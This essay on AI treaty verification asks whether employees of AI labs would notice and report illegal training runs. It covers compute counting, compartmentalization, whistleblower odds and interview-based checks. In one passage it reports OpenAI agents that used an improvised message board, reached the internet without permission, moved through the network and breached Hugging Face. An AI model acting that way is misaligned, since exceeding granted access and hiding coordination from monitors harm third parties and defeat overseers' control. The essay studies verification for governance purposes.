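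The disagreement would be reasonable, because the size of an improvement depends on where researchers measure it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of two designs, the older LSTM and the transformer, which most current models use. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a higher level it needed 29 times as much, and the team extrapolated to about 77 times at the scale of training common in 2017. The transformer would count as significant on any of these figures, but estimates that varied as widely for a lesser invention could range from trivial to important.

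Gundlach and colleagues found that progress can look exponential against one baseline method and nonexistent against another. The gains from the changes they tested also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold. A researcher who tests a method alone may therefore see a larger effect than one who adds it to everything the lab already uses.

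A limit on compute could even hide the benefit of a new method. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithmic progress has mostly favored large training runs, and models an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. In that case, a new method might show no benefit in any lawful experiment but still be valuable to a state secretly training above the limit.

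Colleagues also cannot count on noticing another breach alongside the research. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half required fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ FLOP, to develop. Eight H100-equivalents is half the draft's chip limit, and 10²¹ FLOP is a tenth of its reporting limit.

The draft's wording adds to the uncertainty about which research is banned. Article VIII covers significant improvements, but the commentary would extend the ban to "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". The commentary also includes advances in inference, while the article refers to methods for training. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, is allowed unless it advances general abilities, but a better way to train a medical model may well work for any model. Some restricted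 research is also lawful, because the technical body's Research Controls division classifies restricted research as either prohibited or controlled, and controlled research may continue under monitoring.

A list of permitted techniques is closer to a yes-or-no test. Training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the technical body maintains, and inspectors check the code against it. A training engineer with the list could do the same. How well this worked would depend on how finely the list divided techniques. An entry such as "gradient-based optimizers" would permit nearly any new optimizer, but if entries named exact algorithms, engineers would constantly wonder whether a small change had created a new one. The list also doesn't apply to small runs, where much of the research happens.

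Researchers who are unsure can ask the Research Controls division, which must answer questions about the boundaries, and each state's own agency must explain the categories to researchers in neighboring fields. This would settle many honest disagreements, provided that someone on the team wants an answer. But a project that was lawful when it started can produce a restricted result by accident, so a colleague who remembers that it was cleared may need to reconsider once the results arrive. The draft provides for secure reporting of such discoveries.

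### How a correct reading goes wrong

An employee may understand a rule perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion because an exception applies or the rule has changed.

The technical body can grant carve-outs for any activity that its Director-General deems safe, unless a member of the Executive Council vetoes them. Some carve-outs allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and others may create a presumption that the technical body will approve a run below that limit. The draft's examples, such as medical technology, can show an employee what sort of project might have a carve-out, but not which projects have one.

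Inspection also varies by site. Article VII allows lighter arrangements at facilities that matter to national security, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. A technician who moves from a commercial data center to a military one may no longer see inspectors, which would have been a warning sign at her old site but may be normal at the new one. A company could exploit this by telling staff at an undeclared site that inspectors are absent for national security reasons.

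The Director-General can change the rules overnight, using an emergency power that covers the FLOP limits, the size of a chip cluster and the boundaries of restricted research. Scher and colleagues suggest that the chip limit might have to fall from 16 to eight. If the Director-General made that change on March 1, a lab with two eight-chip servers, lawful in February, would have a covered cluster where it isn't allowed. Article V allows 120 days for consolidation when the agreement begins, but it provides no new grace period when the limit changes. If the Executive Council doesn't approve the change, it lapses after thirty days and the lab is lawful again. An insider relying on outdated rules could therefore miss the breach in March or report a lawful lab in April.

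Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that policymakers need to be able to revise size limits quickly, because better algorithms may make smaller models dangerous, or further work may show that only much larger ones are. But after every quick revision, some staff still think the old limit applies.

### Which rules are easiest to recognize

No agreement is in force, so nobody can test how often staff would recognize a breach of each rule. Based on the draft's wording, the breaches rank roughly as follows, from most to least recognizable.

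| Rule | What one employee can often establish | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chip limit, with hundreds of chips at an unmonitored site | The number of servers and the lack of visible monitoring | Whether the site has lighter inspection |
| Training ban, far above 10²⁴ FLOP | The chips and days used | Whether a carve-out applies |
| Research bans defined by subject, such as chip design | What the project is trying to make | Whether the work is controlled or prohibited |
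| Technique list | Which methods the code uses | How broadly to read an entry |
| Report and approval of a training run | That the run is large enough to need them | What the report contained |
| Chip limit near 16, and retired chips | The chips in one room | Other chips in the building, and the owner's purpose |
| Chip register and transfer notices | That chips are present or moving | The rest of the register, and recent approvals |
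| Ban on research that would "significantly increase" capabilities | The results so far | The effect at larger scale |

The rules at the top concern large physical facts or the declared purpose of a person's own work. For rules lower down, an employee needs documents from elsewhere, and for those at the bottom, no existing document would settle whether the rule was broken. The order would differ for some jobs. For example, a clerk who compiles the chip register is better placed to catch a false entry in it than to notice a large training run.

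Drafters could make most of these rules clearer. For the chip limit, they could replace the speed and memory tests with a published table of how many chips of each model are allowed in one building, such as 16 H100s or nine H200s. Every declared site, including the sensitive ones, could display a certificate at its entrance, so that staff could notice if it was missing. For retired chips, a rule that no AI chip leaves a building without a numbered form would be easier to follow than a definition that counts dead chips as working ones.

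A training limit could use chip-days, which anyone who runs a job scheduler can count. A ban on jobs above 10,000 H100-days would stop an efficient FP8 run at about 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the present limit. It would also stop a 16-bit run with 40% utilization at 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, a size the draft would allow with approval. Harack and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in verification generally. Blunt controls on hardware need little sensitive information, but they hamper legitimate work and probably can't achieve a complete ban. Needing little sensitive information is a considerable advantage for insiders, because ordinary staff are more likely to have information that isn't sensitive.

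Declaration rules should make it impossible to hide a training run just by leaving it out, so that an operator has to enter something false. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a data center records what all its chips are doing, and verifiers check the record by rerunning some of the declared work. A thousand chips provide 168,000 chip-hours a week. If the record has to account for all of those hours, an operator who hides a training run must declare other work in its place, and the staff who were on shift that week may know that the entry is false. Another option, which Harack and colleagues call greenlighting, is to lock the training hardware until the developer receives a license for the run. Someone would then have to bypass the lock to carry out an unreported run, and engineers are much more likely to notice that than a missing report.

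Carve-outs and emergency changes will always cause some errors, but drafters could limit those errors. They could give each carve-out a number, a named project and an expiry date, so that a manager who relies on it can cite it. Emergency changes could include a short grace period for chips that were lawful until then, unless the danger is immediate.

Insiders need the most help with the research ban. Drafters could turn as much of it as possible into lists of subjects and numerical rules. Scher gives the example of a rule that computer code may make up no more than 5% of a model's training data, and suggests limits on AI-generated data because improvements in data are otherwise hard to define. For the rest of the ban, Scher proposes that high-risk organizations register their research plans with the verifier before starting. A colleague would then need to know only whether the project is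 registered and whether the work matches the plan. Reviewers would have to predict the project's effect on future models. Scher acknowledges that this is inherently difficult, so reviewers would sometimes approve research they should have stopped, and staff who checked the registration would find nothing wrong.

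## Who sees which part, and why many witnesses may produce no report

One employee often can't tell whether a training run is legal, but a large AI project has hundreds of employees. Baker and colleagues base their case for whistleblower programs largely on that number, because big groups find it hard to collude without a leak. This is a good argument about people who know they are keeping a secret. Whether it also applies to coworkers who don't know depends on what they learn in their jobs.

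### From role to fragment

Baker and colleagues list the employees who would have information about three kinds of violation. The list is shortest for a false declaration, with three groups: the researchers and engineers on the declared project, the officials who ordered or coordinated the deception, and the specialists who defeated any monitoring equipment. For undeclared work in a known data center, it also includes the staff who manage the cluster. The list is longest for a hidden data center, with seven groups, including builders, suppliers and the finance department.

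A person can have information about a violation without recognizing it as one. The officials who gave the orders know about the violation, and a specialist who disables a monitoring device almost certainly does too, but the others usually have only a piece of the information.

| Role | What it usually sees | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher or training engineer | The model, the data, the number format, and whether training started from an older model | What the state declared, and what other teams ran |
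| Cluster operator | The number of chips and the hours each job ran | What the job was for, and often the format and utilization |
| Construction and maintenance staff | The building, its power and cooling, the rows of servers | Whether the site is in the chip register |
| Supplier's staff | What the customer bought and where it went | Where the goods went next, and their use |
| Finance and procurement staff | Invoices, rental contracts and the total cost | The number of operations, and which project used the chips |
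| Legal staff | The declarations and approvals | Whether the machines did what the documents describe |
| Manager | Several of these fragments, and the reason for the project | Sometimes nothing |

The manager is the most likely to understand a breach and also the most likely to be an accomplice. Among the others, legal staff and cluster operators have the most complementary knowledge, since legal staff know what the company promised and operators know what its machines did. In most companies these two groups have little reason to talk.

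Hiding a project can add witnesses. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data center underwater to hide it from satellites. The state may have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, whose staff would then know about the site. Tampering with monitoring hardware also requires scarce experts. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and thought that perhaps a handful of groups, who know each other, were very good at attacking hardware. These experts would recognize what they were doing, so the insiders who see part of a breach without recognizing it are mostly in the larger workforce around them.

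### How many people there are

To show the size of that workforce, Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three well-known models. OpenAI's GPT-4 had 287, Meta's Llama 3 had 529 and Google DeepMind's Gemini had 1,254. Of these, 85, 222 and 712 respectively were "core" contributors, though the companies define contributors differently. The lists also leave out many people who might see a breach, such as maintenance workers and suppliers' staff. GPT-4's count excludes Microsoft, which designed the infrastructure used to train the model.

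Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies together have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 names on six papers and announcements, including 470 for GPT-5 and 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, then rounded up generously for companies that publish no such lists, such as Anthropic and xAI. Their count for Llama 3 is 559 and the other team's is 529, so even counting names on a published paper leaves some room for judgment. Three Chinese models had far fewer contributors: 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Qwen3 and 168 for Kimi K2.

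A secret project could be smaller still. Scher and colleagues think the people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds. They cite David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. By contrast, the main chip companies and their suppliers employ around a million people. Few would see a training run, but some would see chips go somewhere unexpected.

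### What a group knows and no member knows

In computer science, a group has *distributed knowledge* of a fact if someone who knew everything each member knows would know it. Halpern and Moses (1990) use the term in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, which studies networks of computers where each machine can act only on its own information. In their simplest example, one member knows ψ and another knows that ψ implies φ. Neither knows φ, but the group has distributed knowledge of it.

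The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) gives an everyday example in which Alice and Betty each have a daughter, who may be at the playground or the library. Each girl has been told to phone her mother if she is at the playground without the other. If neither phone rings, Alice can work out that if her daughter is at the playground, Betty's is too, and Betty can work out the reverse. If they share what they know, they learn that the girls are in the same place, which neither could have known alone.

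Halpern and Moses arrange the possible states of a group's knowledge in order of strength:

- D: the group has distributed knowledge of the fact;
- S: someone in the group knows it;
- E: everyone in the group knows it;
- C: it is common knowledge, so everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Each state implies the ones above it in the list. A verifier who relies on insiders needs only S, because one person who recognizes the breach can report it. Halpern and Moses call the step from D to a stronger state "fact discovery". Their example is deadlock, in which several computers are waiting for one another. Each computer has information only about what it is waiting for, so a detection program has to gather this information before any part of the system can detect the deadlock.

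In the earlier example, a thousand H100s ran for 14 days. The job scheduler's operator knows how many chips ran and for how long. A training engineer knows that the run used FP8, a performance engineer knows that utilization was 50%, and a lawyer knows that the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and that no carve-out applies. Together these facts imply that the run used about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and breached the treaty. The four people have distributed knowledge of the breach, but none of them individually knows that it happened.

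If the lawyer were absent and nobody else had learned the limit, the remaining three could pool everything they know and still not discover the breach, because the group would no longer have even distributed knowledge of it. The same happens if the only people who know that no carve-out exists work for the verifier. Colleagues can combine scattered facts by talking to each other, but a fact that nobody in the company knows has to come from outside.

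The definition describes an ideal reasoner who draws every conclusion that follows from the group's facts. Four real people could mention all four figures in one meeting and still not multiply them.

Scher considers a measure under which five or more employees from different divisions would periodically attest that no restricted research is under way or planned. If each signs on the basis of their own work, every statement can be sincere while the company breaks the rules. The idea is modeled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law under which chief executives and finance chiefs certify their company's financial reports each quarter and face criminal penalties for false statements. An executive who risks prison has a reason to find out what employees in different divisions know before signing. Scher considers attestations cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary, which seems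 right, because in a state-run violation the executive who gathers this information would probably be an accomplice.

### From many witnesses to one report

The argument from numbers is easy to write down. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of seeing a breach, recognizing it and reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of the 287 contributors to GPT-4 had an independent 1% chance, *p*, of reporting a breach, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94%. The verifier would probably hear about the breach even if almost every employee failed to report it. If *p* were 0.1%, however, the chance of at least one report would fall to 25%. Nobody has measured *p* for an AI treaty, so we don't know which figure is closer to the truth.

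The employees needn't all have the same chance of reporting. If only 20 of the 287 can notice anything, but each of them has a 14% chance of reporting, the average over all 287 is still about 1% and the chance of at least one report is about 95%. Unequal chances don't by themselves make a report less likely, but the inspected party would know which 20 people to vet.

The most important assumption is that witnesses make mistakes independently. Suppose the company never told its staff that FP8 operations count in full. Every engineer who checked the thousand-chip run would convert it to 16-bit terms, get about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and conclude that the run needs approval but is within the limit. All 287 potential witnesses would make the same mistake.

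If there is an 80% chance of such shared ignorance, the chance of a report is 0.2 × 94%, or about 19%. Adding witnesses barely helps, because the chance of a report cannot exceed 20%.

| People on the project | Independent, 1% each | Independent, 0.1% each | 1% each, with an 80% chance of shared ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 3% | 5% |
| 168 (Kimi K2) | 82% | 15% | 16% |
| 287 (GPT-4) | 94% | 25% | 19% |
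| 1,254 (Gemini) | over 99.9% | 71% | 20% |

Shared ignorance makes it less likely that the verifier receives any report, even if the average person's chance of reporting stays the same. It lowers that average from 1% to 0.2%, but suppose the people who do know the rule are five times as likely to report, which brings the average back to 1%. The chance of at least one report is still only 20%. In the one case in five where people know the rule, the verifier would receive about 14 reports on average, and in the other four it would receive none.

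For the same reason, reducing shared ignorance helps far more than making each person likelier to report. Starting from 19%, doubling everyone's chance of reporting from 1% to 2% raises the result by only about one percentage point. Halving the chance of shared ignorance, from 80% to 40%, raises it to 57%. Having departments learn the rules from different sources would also help. If the 287 people work in five departments of equal size, and each department separately has an 80% chance of not knowing the rule, the chance of a report is about 37%, almost double the original 19%. A single company-wide training course with an error in it would lose that advantage.

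Experimental evidence suggests that a group is less likely to report a problem than it would be if its members acted independently. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires while smoke poured into the room through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. If students in groups of three had acted independently, someone would have reported it in 98% of the groups, but someone did in only three of the eight. Many who didn't report it had decided that the smoke was steam or something else harmless, apparently because the others seemed calm. The sample was small, and colleagues, unlike these strangers, can talk to each other over months. Still, an engineer who wonders about a training run is likely to be reassured in the same way by seeing 286 people carry on with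 their work.

### Oak Ridge and Biopreparat

*Compartmentalization* means dividing work so that each person learns only what their task requires. The standard example is the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. About 22,000 people worked there at its peak. Many of the control panel operators were young women not long out of high school, who turned dials to keep needles within a set range. Denise Kiernan recounts in *The Girls of Atomic City* (2013) that supervisors taught them what to do without telling them what it was for, and that most found out only when news of Hiroshima broke in August 1945.

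This ignorance did little harm to the plant's production. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who oversaw the site, describes in *The Road to Trinity* (1987) a production race between the operators and a team of scientists under the physicist Ernest Lawrence. The operators won because the scientists kept stopping to investigate small movements of the needles.

Ignorance hampered the work much more at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb. In *"Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!"* (1985), the physicist Richard Feynman recalls a group of young soldiers who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing why. They completed three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them what they were working on, they invented better methods and completed nine problems in three months. The new methods explain part of the gain, but Feynman credits the soldiers'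 new interest in the work for those methods.

The two stories are compatible because designing a calculation, unlike watching a dial, isn't routine work. The same distinction probably applies to AI. A company could keep its technicians and electricians ignorant of a training run's purpose with almost no effect on their work, but researchers who don't know what they are trying to improve would make slow progress. A violator would therefore find it easiest to keep the facts from people in the lower-skilled and more numerous jobs.

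Oak Ridge is an imperfect parallel, because few Americans in 1944 had heard of nuclear fission and the workers had no treaty to enforce. AI staff in 2026 know what a training run is. They would not know the total, the treaty's rule or the declaration, and a manager can withhold that information without armed guards.

Biopreparat, a Soviet organization that developed biological weapons, is a closer comparison because it breached a treaty. The Soviet Union set it up in the early 1970s, around the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and presented it as a civilian enterprise. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that it had more than 30,000 staff at its peak. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes layers of cover stories, which the program called legends. The first was that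 the laboratories did ordinary civilian research. Staff who saw too much to believe that could hear a second, that the work was a defense against other countries' weapons.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run an institute in Leningrad, was the first senior insider to give Western governments a detailed account. He defected to Britain in 1989, about fifteen years after the organization began, and Alibek followed in 1992. Both men had held posts that let them see how the separate parts of the work fit together.

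Some of the 30,000 did recognize the breach. By Alibek's account, an official told him when he joined that the treaty banned such weapons, but added that the Americans were surely cheating too, and Alibek believed him. Others were afraid, or had no safe way to contact a foreign government. Biopreparat shows that a breach can involve tens of thousands of people for many years before a detailed report gets out, but it doesn't show how much of the silence came from ignorance.

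### A technician who worked it out

In 2003, Mark Klein, a technician at the US telephone company AT&T, began working at its Folsom Street office in San Francisco. In a 2006 sworn declaration for a lawsuit against AT&T, he described a locked room there that ordinary technicians could not enter. Klein never worked in the room, but he maintained the fiber-optic cables that carried internet traffic, and he found that a cabinet split the light in those cables and sent a copy of the signal into the room. He concluded that the National Security Agency was collecting internet traffic in bulk.

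Several things made this possible. The cables crossed the boundary of the secret compartment, so Klein's ordinary work extended up to it. Klein had three engineering documents, one of which listed the equipment inside, including a machine for analyzing large volumes of traffic. Colleagues mentioned similar cabinets in Seattle, San Jose, Los Angeles and San Diego, which suggested a national program. Klein had also heard that the agency had interviewed a technician for a special job, which suggested that the agency was responsible.

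Klein worked out the general picture, and documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 later supported it. But in 2015 a federal judge in a related case held that Klein could only speculate about what data the equipment in the room processed and why. A verifier in the same position would have had good reason to investigate, but not yet proof of a breach. Klein also took years to go public, and did so only after he had retired and newspapers had reported on warrantless surveillance.

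George Koval, a Soviet agent at Oak Ridge, had a similar advantage. As a US Army health physics officer, he measured radiation in many parts of the site (Ann Hagedorn, *Sleeper Agent*, 2021). Koval had trained as a chemist in Moscow and was looking for secrets, so his case is a poor guide to what an ordinary employee would notice. But both cases suggest that people whose jobs cross compartments are more useful to a verifier than their rank implies. In an AI company, these might include network technicians, safety officers and the people who allocate chips among projects.

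### How divided AI companies are now

AI companies compartmentalize their work, though it is hard to establish how strictly. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had adopted a system called "tenting", in which only people admitted to a project get information about it. The system covered the development of o1, an early reasoning model, and separated teams' code, data and conversations. A forbidden training run under such a system would have few witnesses who knew its purpose, even if the company had thousands of employees.

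Other evidence suggests that companies compartmentalize information less strictly. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck, an AI safety researcher outside the companies, accepts that there is "some compartmentalization" but estimates that a technical employee probably closes more than half of the gap between what a well-connected outsider knows and what the chief executive knows. Researchers also exchange rumors across companies, and some have told Buck what seemed to be important proprietary information. This is one person's judgment about information useful for AI safety. An employee could know a lot about a new model's character without knowing anything about its total FLOP.

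Recent leaks have the same limitation. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and disagreements about whether to train new models at all. Such knowledge clearly circulates, and some people are willing to pass it on. But a model's abilities are interesting and easy to talk about, so news of them is more likely to spread than a utilization figure or the text of a declaration.

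Weak security would also make secrets harder to keep. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some OpenAI staff had argued since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 that the company's controls were lax enough for outsiders, including foreign governments, to obtain sensitive information about its technology. Two people told Reuters that the company has begun to change its approach. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that OpenAI has also parted ways with three researchers who, the company said, violated its protocols for handling such information. Companies have good reasons to protect their secrets from thieves, but the same measures make it riskier for an employee to ask another team about its chips, and employees piece together scattered facts by asking such questions.

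Several people at OpenAI saw warning signs before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the company's technical report. Around the end of May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop.

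At least two groups saw part of the problem, and the test continued. If the on-call staff hadn't heard about the earlier sightings, OpenAI as a whole had a stronger warning than anyone on duty. If they had heard, they had the relevant information and misjudged it, so better communication would not have been enough.

Buck expects companies to become more secretive if AI starts to accelerate its own development, since a company with a secure lead would feel less pressure to release its models. A treaty would also matter most then, so today's companies, where information gets out fairly easily, may be a poor guide to what a verifier would face.

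### Fewer people behind each part

Automation directly reduces the number of witnesses. Nolan reported that Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's new code by June 2026. The leading companies are also trying to automate their researchers' work. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. People who supervise the work could still notice a breach, but someone who approves a large change has usually spent less time with it than the people who would once have written it.

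Suppose automation cut a team of 287 to 60. If each person independently had a 1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would fall from 94% to 45%. Each of the 60 would need about a 4.7% chance to bring it back to 94%. That is possible, because a person who directs AI agents through a whole project may see its data, code and total compute, which used to be spread over several jobs. The remaining staff could therefore be better placed to notice a breach than the people they replaced. But they may not look at these things, and a company that wants to hide a run can choose carefully whom to keep.

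Scher considers the extreme case in which AI systems become good enough at AI research that it requires only compute, whereas most of it now requires human experts as well. A secret data center could then do the research with hardly any researchers to interview. Baker and colleagues think some people would remain even then, including leaders, the overseers of deployed systems, and the workers who build and maintain data centers. The construction and maintenance workers can see the building, but of these groups they are the least likely to know what a training run contains.

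AI systems that do research or engineering could also become witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train such systems to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A system that writes code for every part of a project might see more parts of a breach than any employee. A violator could remove the refusal and reporting behavior or never train it in, but whoever did this would know why.

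## What employees need to be told, and how to check their knowledge against declarations

A verifier can deal with scattered knowledge by teaching employees enough about the agreement to judge whether their employer is complying. Or it can ask them for plain facts, such as which number format a training run used, and judge compliance itself.

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and found that at least 90% of these people knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. The sample contains only people who reported successfully, so it can't show how many of their colleagues had a piece of the evidence and never understood it. But it suggests that a verifier who only opens a reporting channel will hear mainly from people who already understand the breach.

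### Five levels of information

A verifier who chooses teaching has to decide how much to teach. In rough order of cost, employees could learn

1. that the agreement exists, and where to report;
2. the rules that apply to their own jobs;
3. how to count the quantities in those rules;
4. what their employer declared about their own work;
5. which carve-outs apply to it.

An employee who knows only that an agreement exists can still recognize open deceit, such as a manager asking her to unplug a camera before an inspection. Telling her about the agreement requires little more than a poster and a phone number, and reveals no secrets. She should also be told that she is allowed to report. Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues voids any non-disclosure agreement that would stop her, which few people would guess. Beri and Baker recommend press releases and mandatory training, noting that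 the whistleblower programs of two US financial regulators started slowly, possibly because too few people knew about them.

A 1973 CIA directive, cited by Scher, is a precedent for asking staff to report without first making them experts. The agency's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report any activities that "might be construed" as outside its charter, so they didn't have to settle the legal question. Their replies went into a file of about 700 pages, known as the "family jewels", which described wiretaps on journalists and the opening of private mail. But the order came from the top, and the leaders of a state that was breaking a treaty would be unlikely to issue one like it.

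At the second level, a technician learns that throwing away a dead H100 is a breach, and a training engineer learns that a run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval, which she can ask to see. The treaty's text would presumably be public, so teaching it would mainly take staff time. An hour a year for the roughly 5,000 technical staff of the top AI companies adds up to less than three working years. For the million or so people at chip companies and their suppliers, it adds up to more than 500, so it makes sense to fit the teaching to the job, such as giving a driver one sentence about transfer notices.

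Scher considers it relatively cheap to teach high-risk researchers the rules, the penalties and the ways to report, and compares this to the insider-threat training that the United States requires for contractors' employees with security clearances. The draft requires each state's agency to explain the research restrictions. That duty should also cover the limits on AI training and the chip rules, and extend to technicians and drivers.

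The counting rules are also public, and employees who know them can recognize breaches near the limits. An engineer who has learned them won't halve her FP8 total or apply the 10²⁴ limit to a model older than the agreement. But the rules only help people who have most of the inputs, and a cluster operator often doesn't. Baker and colleagues list knowledge tests among the measures that could encourage staff to report. A test that asked staff to count the compute used in a few sample runs would also show who can apply the rules correctly.

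Secrecy becomes a problem at the fourth level, where an employee sees what her company declared about her own work. She can spot false entries, and may discover that the company filed no report at all. If she sees only those parts of the declaration, she already knows much of what they contain. But a data engineer might still learn the model's size or total compute, which a company that strictly divides its projects would keep from her, and a paper copy could reach people outside the company.

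Telling employees about exceptions would mostly prevent false alarms, though it would also expose a manager who falsely claims a medical exception. A full list could reveal military projects or unreleased products, so the verifier could instead look up an employee's project and tell her only whether an exception covers it. Beri and Baker suggest that a whistleblower office include an advice body to help people determine whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation. This body could handle the lookups.

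The first two levels are worth teaching to employees because doing so is inexpensive and reveals nothing sensitive. The case for teaching weakens from the third level on, because the verifier can do the arithmetic and check the declarations and exceptions with less risk of error or leaks.

### Reading the declaration in a supervised room

Baker and colleagues note that employees who know of no violation may still know something inconsistent with a declaration. To find out, the verifier could ask an employee, during an interview, to check the declarations that concern her work. But the company doesn't want the verifier to read its training code, and the verifier doesn't want the company to watch what the employee looks at.

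Their "low-tech" solution uses an ordinary personal computer:

1. The company loads the declared information onto the computer, such as its training code and a record of how it divided its computing power among projects.
2. A company representative oversees the computer, so that nobody uses it for anything else.
3. The verifier takes a cryptographic hash of the files. This is a short string calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters a single character. The verifier compares it with the hash of the claims that the company made elsewhere.
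4. The employee reads the parts that concern her work. Representatives of both sides supervise her, but neither can see the screen or the keyboard.

The verifier then knows that the employee has reviewed the declaration, and the company knows that the verifier hasn't seen it. The company can't see her screen either, which makes her harder to intimidate. She can report any discrepancy to the verifier in private, in a building the verifier has secured.

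The hash prevents a company from showing its staff a true account while giving the verifier a false one. If the engineer's screen shows FP8 and the company's other filing lists 16-bit, the two hashes won't match. A match shows only that the claims are the same, and the employee's role is to judge whether they are true.

A short declaration is easy to guess from its hash. If a file contained only a total between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, rounded to two significant figures, there would be 180 possible values, and the verifier could instantly hash them all to find the match. The company can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file. The hash also covers the file and not the screen, so a doctored computer could display one document and hash another. Harack and colleagues think that extensive controls on digital systems might establish with high certainty that particular staff saw particular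 information at a particular time, but a verifier would have to check those controls too.

The hash would matter less under the draft by Scher and colleagues, because the verifier would already have the code and data of each reported run and could show an engineer its own copy. The private screen would still keep her employer from watching her read it.

### Asking for facts instead

Baker and colleagues also describe an alternative, in which the employee shares information that should match the declaration and the verifier compares the two. She doesn't need to know the rules. The verifier asks what she worked on in March, which chips the job used, and whether training started from an existing model.

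The questions have to be about facts the employee works with. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) proposes that a US government agency regularly interview employees of frontier AI companies about the most impressive and most worrying capabilities they have seen, how much AI is speeding up research, and the company's safety plans and culture. These questions are good for early warning but too broad for checking a declaration, because an engineer's opinion that a model is alarming doesn't contradict anything the company declared about chips or FLOP.

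Regular interviews also help when employees can't contact a verifier themselves. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out that a determined state might block such contact physically or digitally. They suggest regular in-person contact, for instance through semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has a set list of topics but can follow up on answers. When inspecting an AI developer, they would combine interviews with audits of documents and training records, so that inspectors could compare what people say with what the company wrote down.

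Scher and Thiergart rate interviews as highly feasible within a year. They note that interviews can test whether a company is keeping loosely defined safety commitments, while many technical methods can only verify narrow claims about a model.

Asking employees for facts reveals more to the verifier than the reading room does. Number formats and utilization are valuable to rivals, and a verifier who interviewed fifty engineers could work out much of how a company trains its models. Baker and colleagues would restrict interviews to a narrow, agreed set of questions and preferably use technology that protects confidential information. For example, an engineer could type her answers into a computer that checks them against the declaration and tells the verifier only whether they match.

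Harack and colleagues describe the theoretical extreme, in which each person passes on only a yes or a no, and the system adds up the answers before either side sees the result. This suits the reading room better, because an employee who has just compared the declaration with what she knows can answer yes or no to "is anything wrong?" But if one person in two hundred answers yes, the verifier learns only that there may be a problem somewhere.

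### One run, checked both ways

In the earlier example, a thousand H100s train one new model for 14 days. The company declares a 16-bit run at 40% utilization, totaling 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and inspectors approve it. In fact the engineers use FP8 and reach 50% utilization, so the total is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the run breaks the ban. The training engineer who set the number format has never heard that the format matters to the treaty.

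In the reading room, she reads the line that says "16-bit" and knows that it is wrong. She can recognize this without knowing that a limit exists. If the company had declared only the total, she would probably have missed the error, because she couldn't have checked the total without the utilization and the counting rule. Declarations should therefore list the inputs to a total as well as the total.

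If the verifier asks for facts instead, the engineer says "FP8", and the verifier finds that this doesn't match the declaration. The cluster operator confirms that the run used a thousand chips for 14 days. Whether the run broke the ban now depends on the utilization, so the verifier asks a performance engineer, who says it was 50%. None of the three needs to realize that they have described a breach, but the verifier has to think to ask about the number format.

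The two methods differ more when the company hides the run altogether. It then has no declaration of that run to show the engineer, and will probably show her one for some other project. She would notice the omission only if she could see the complete list of declared runs, which is far more sensitive than a single entry. Asking her what she worked on in March works better, because she will describe a run that the verifier has no report of.

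Having employees read the declaration works better than interviewing them when it contains a falsehood that no outsider would think to ask about. For example, if the company cut a second stage of training out of the code it declared, an interviewer might never ask about it, but the engineer who wrote that stage could see within minutes that it is missing.

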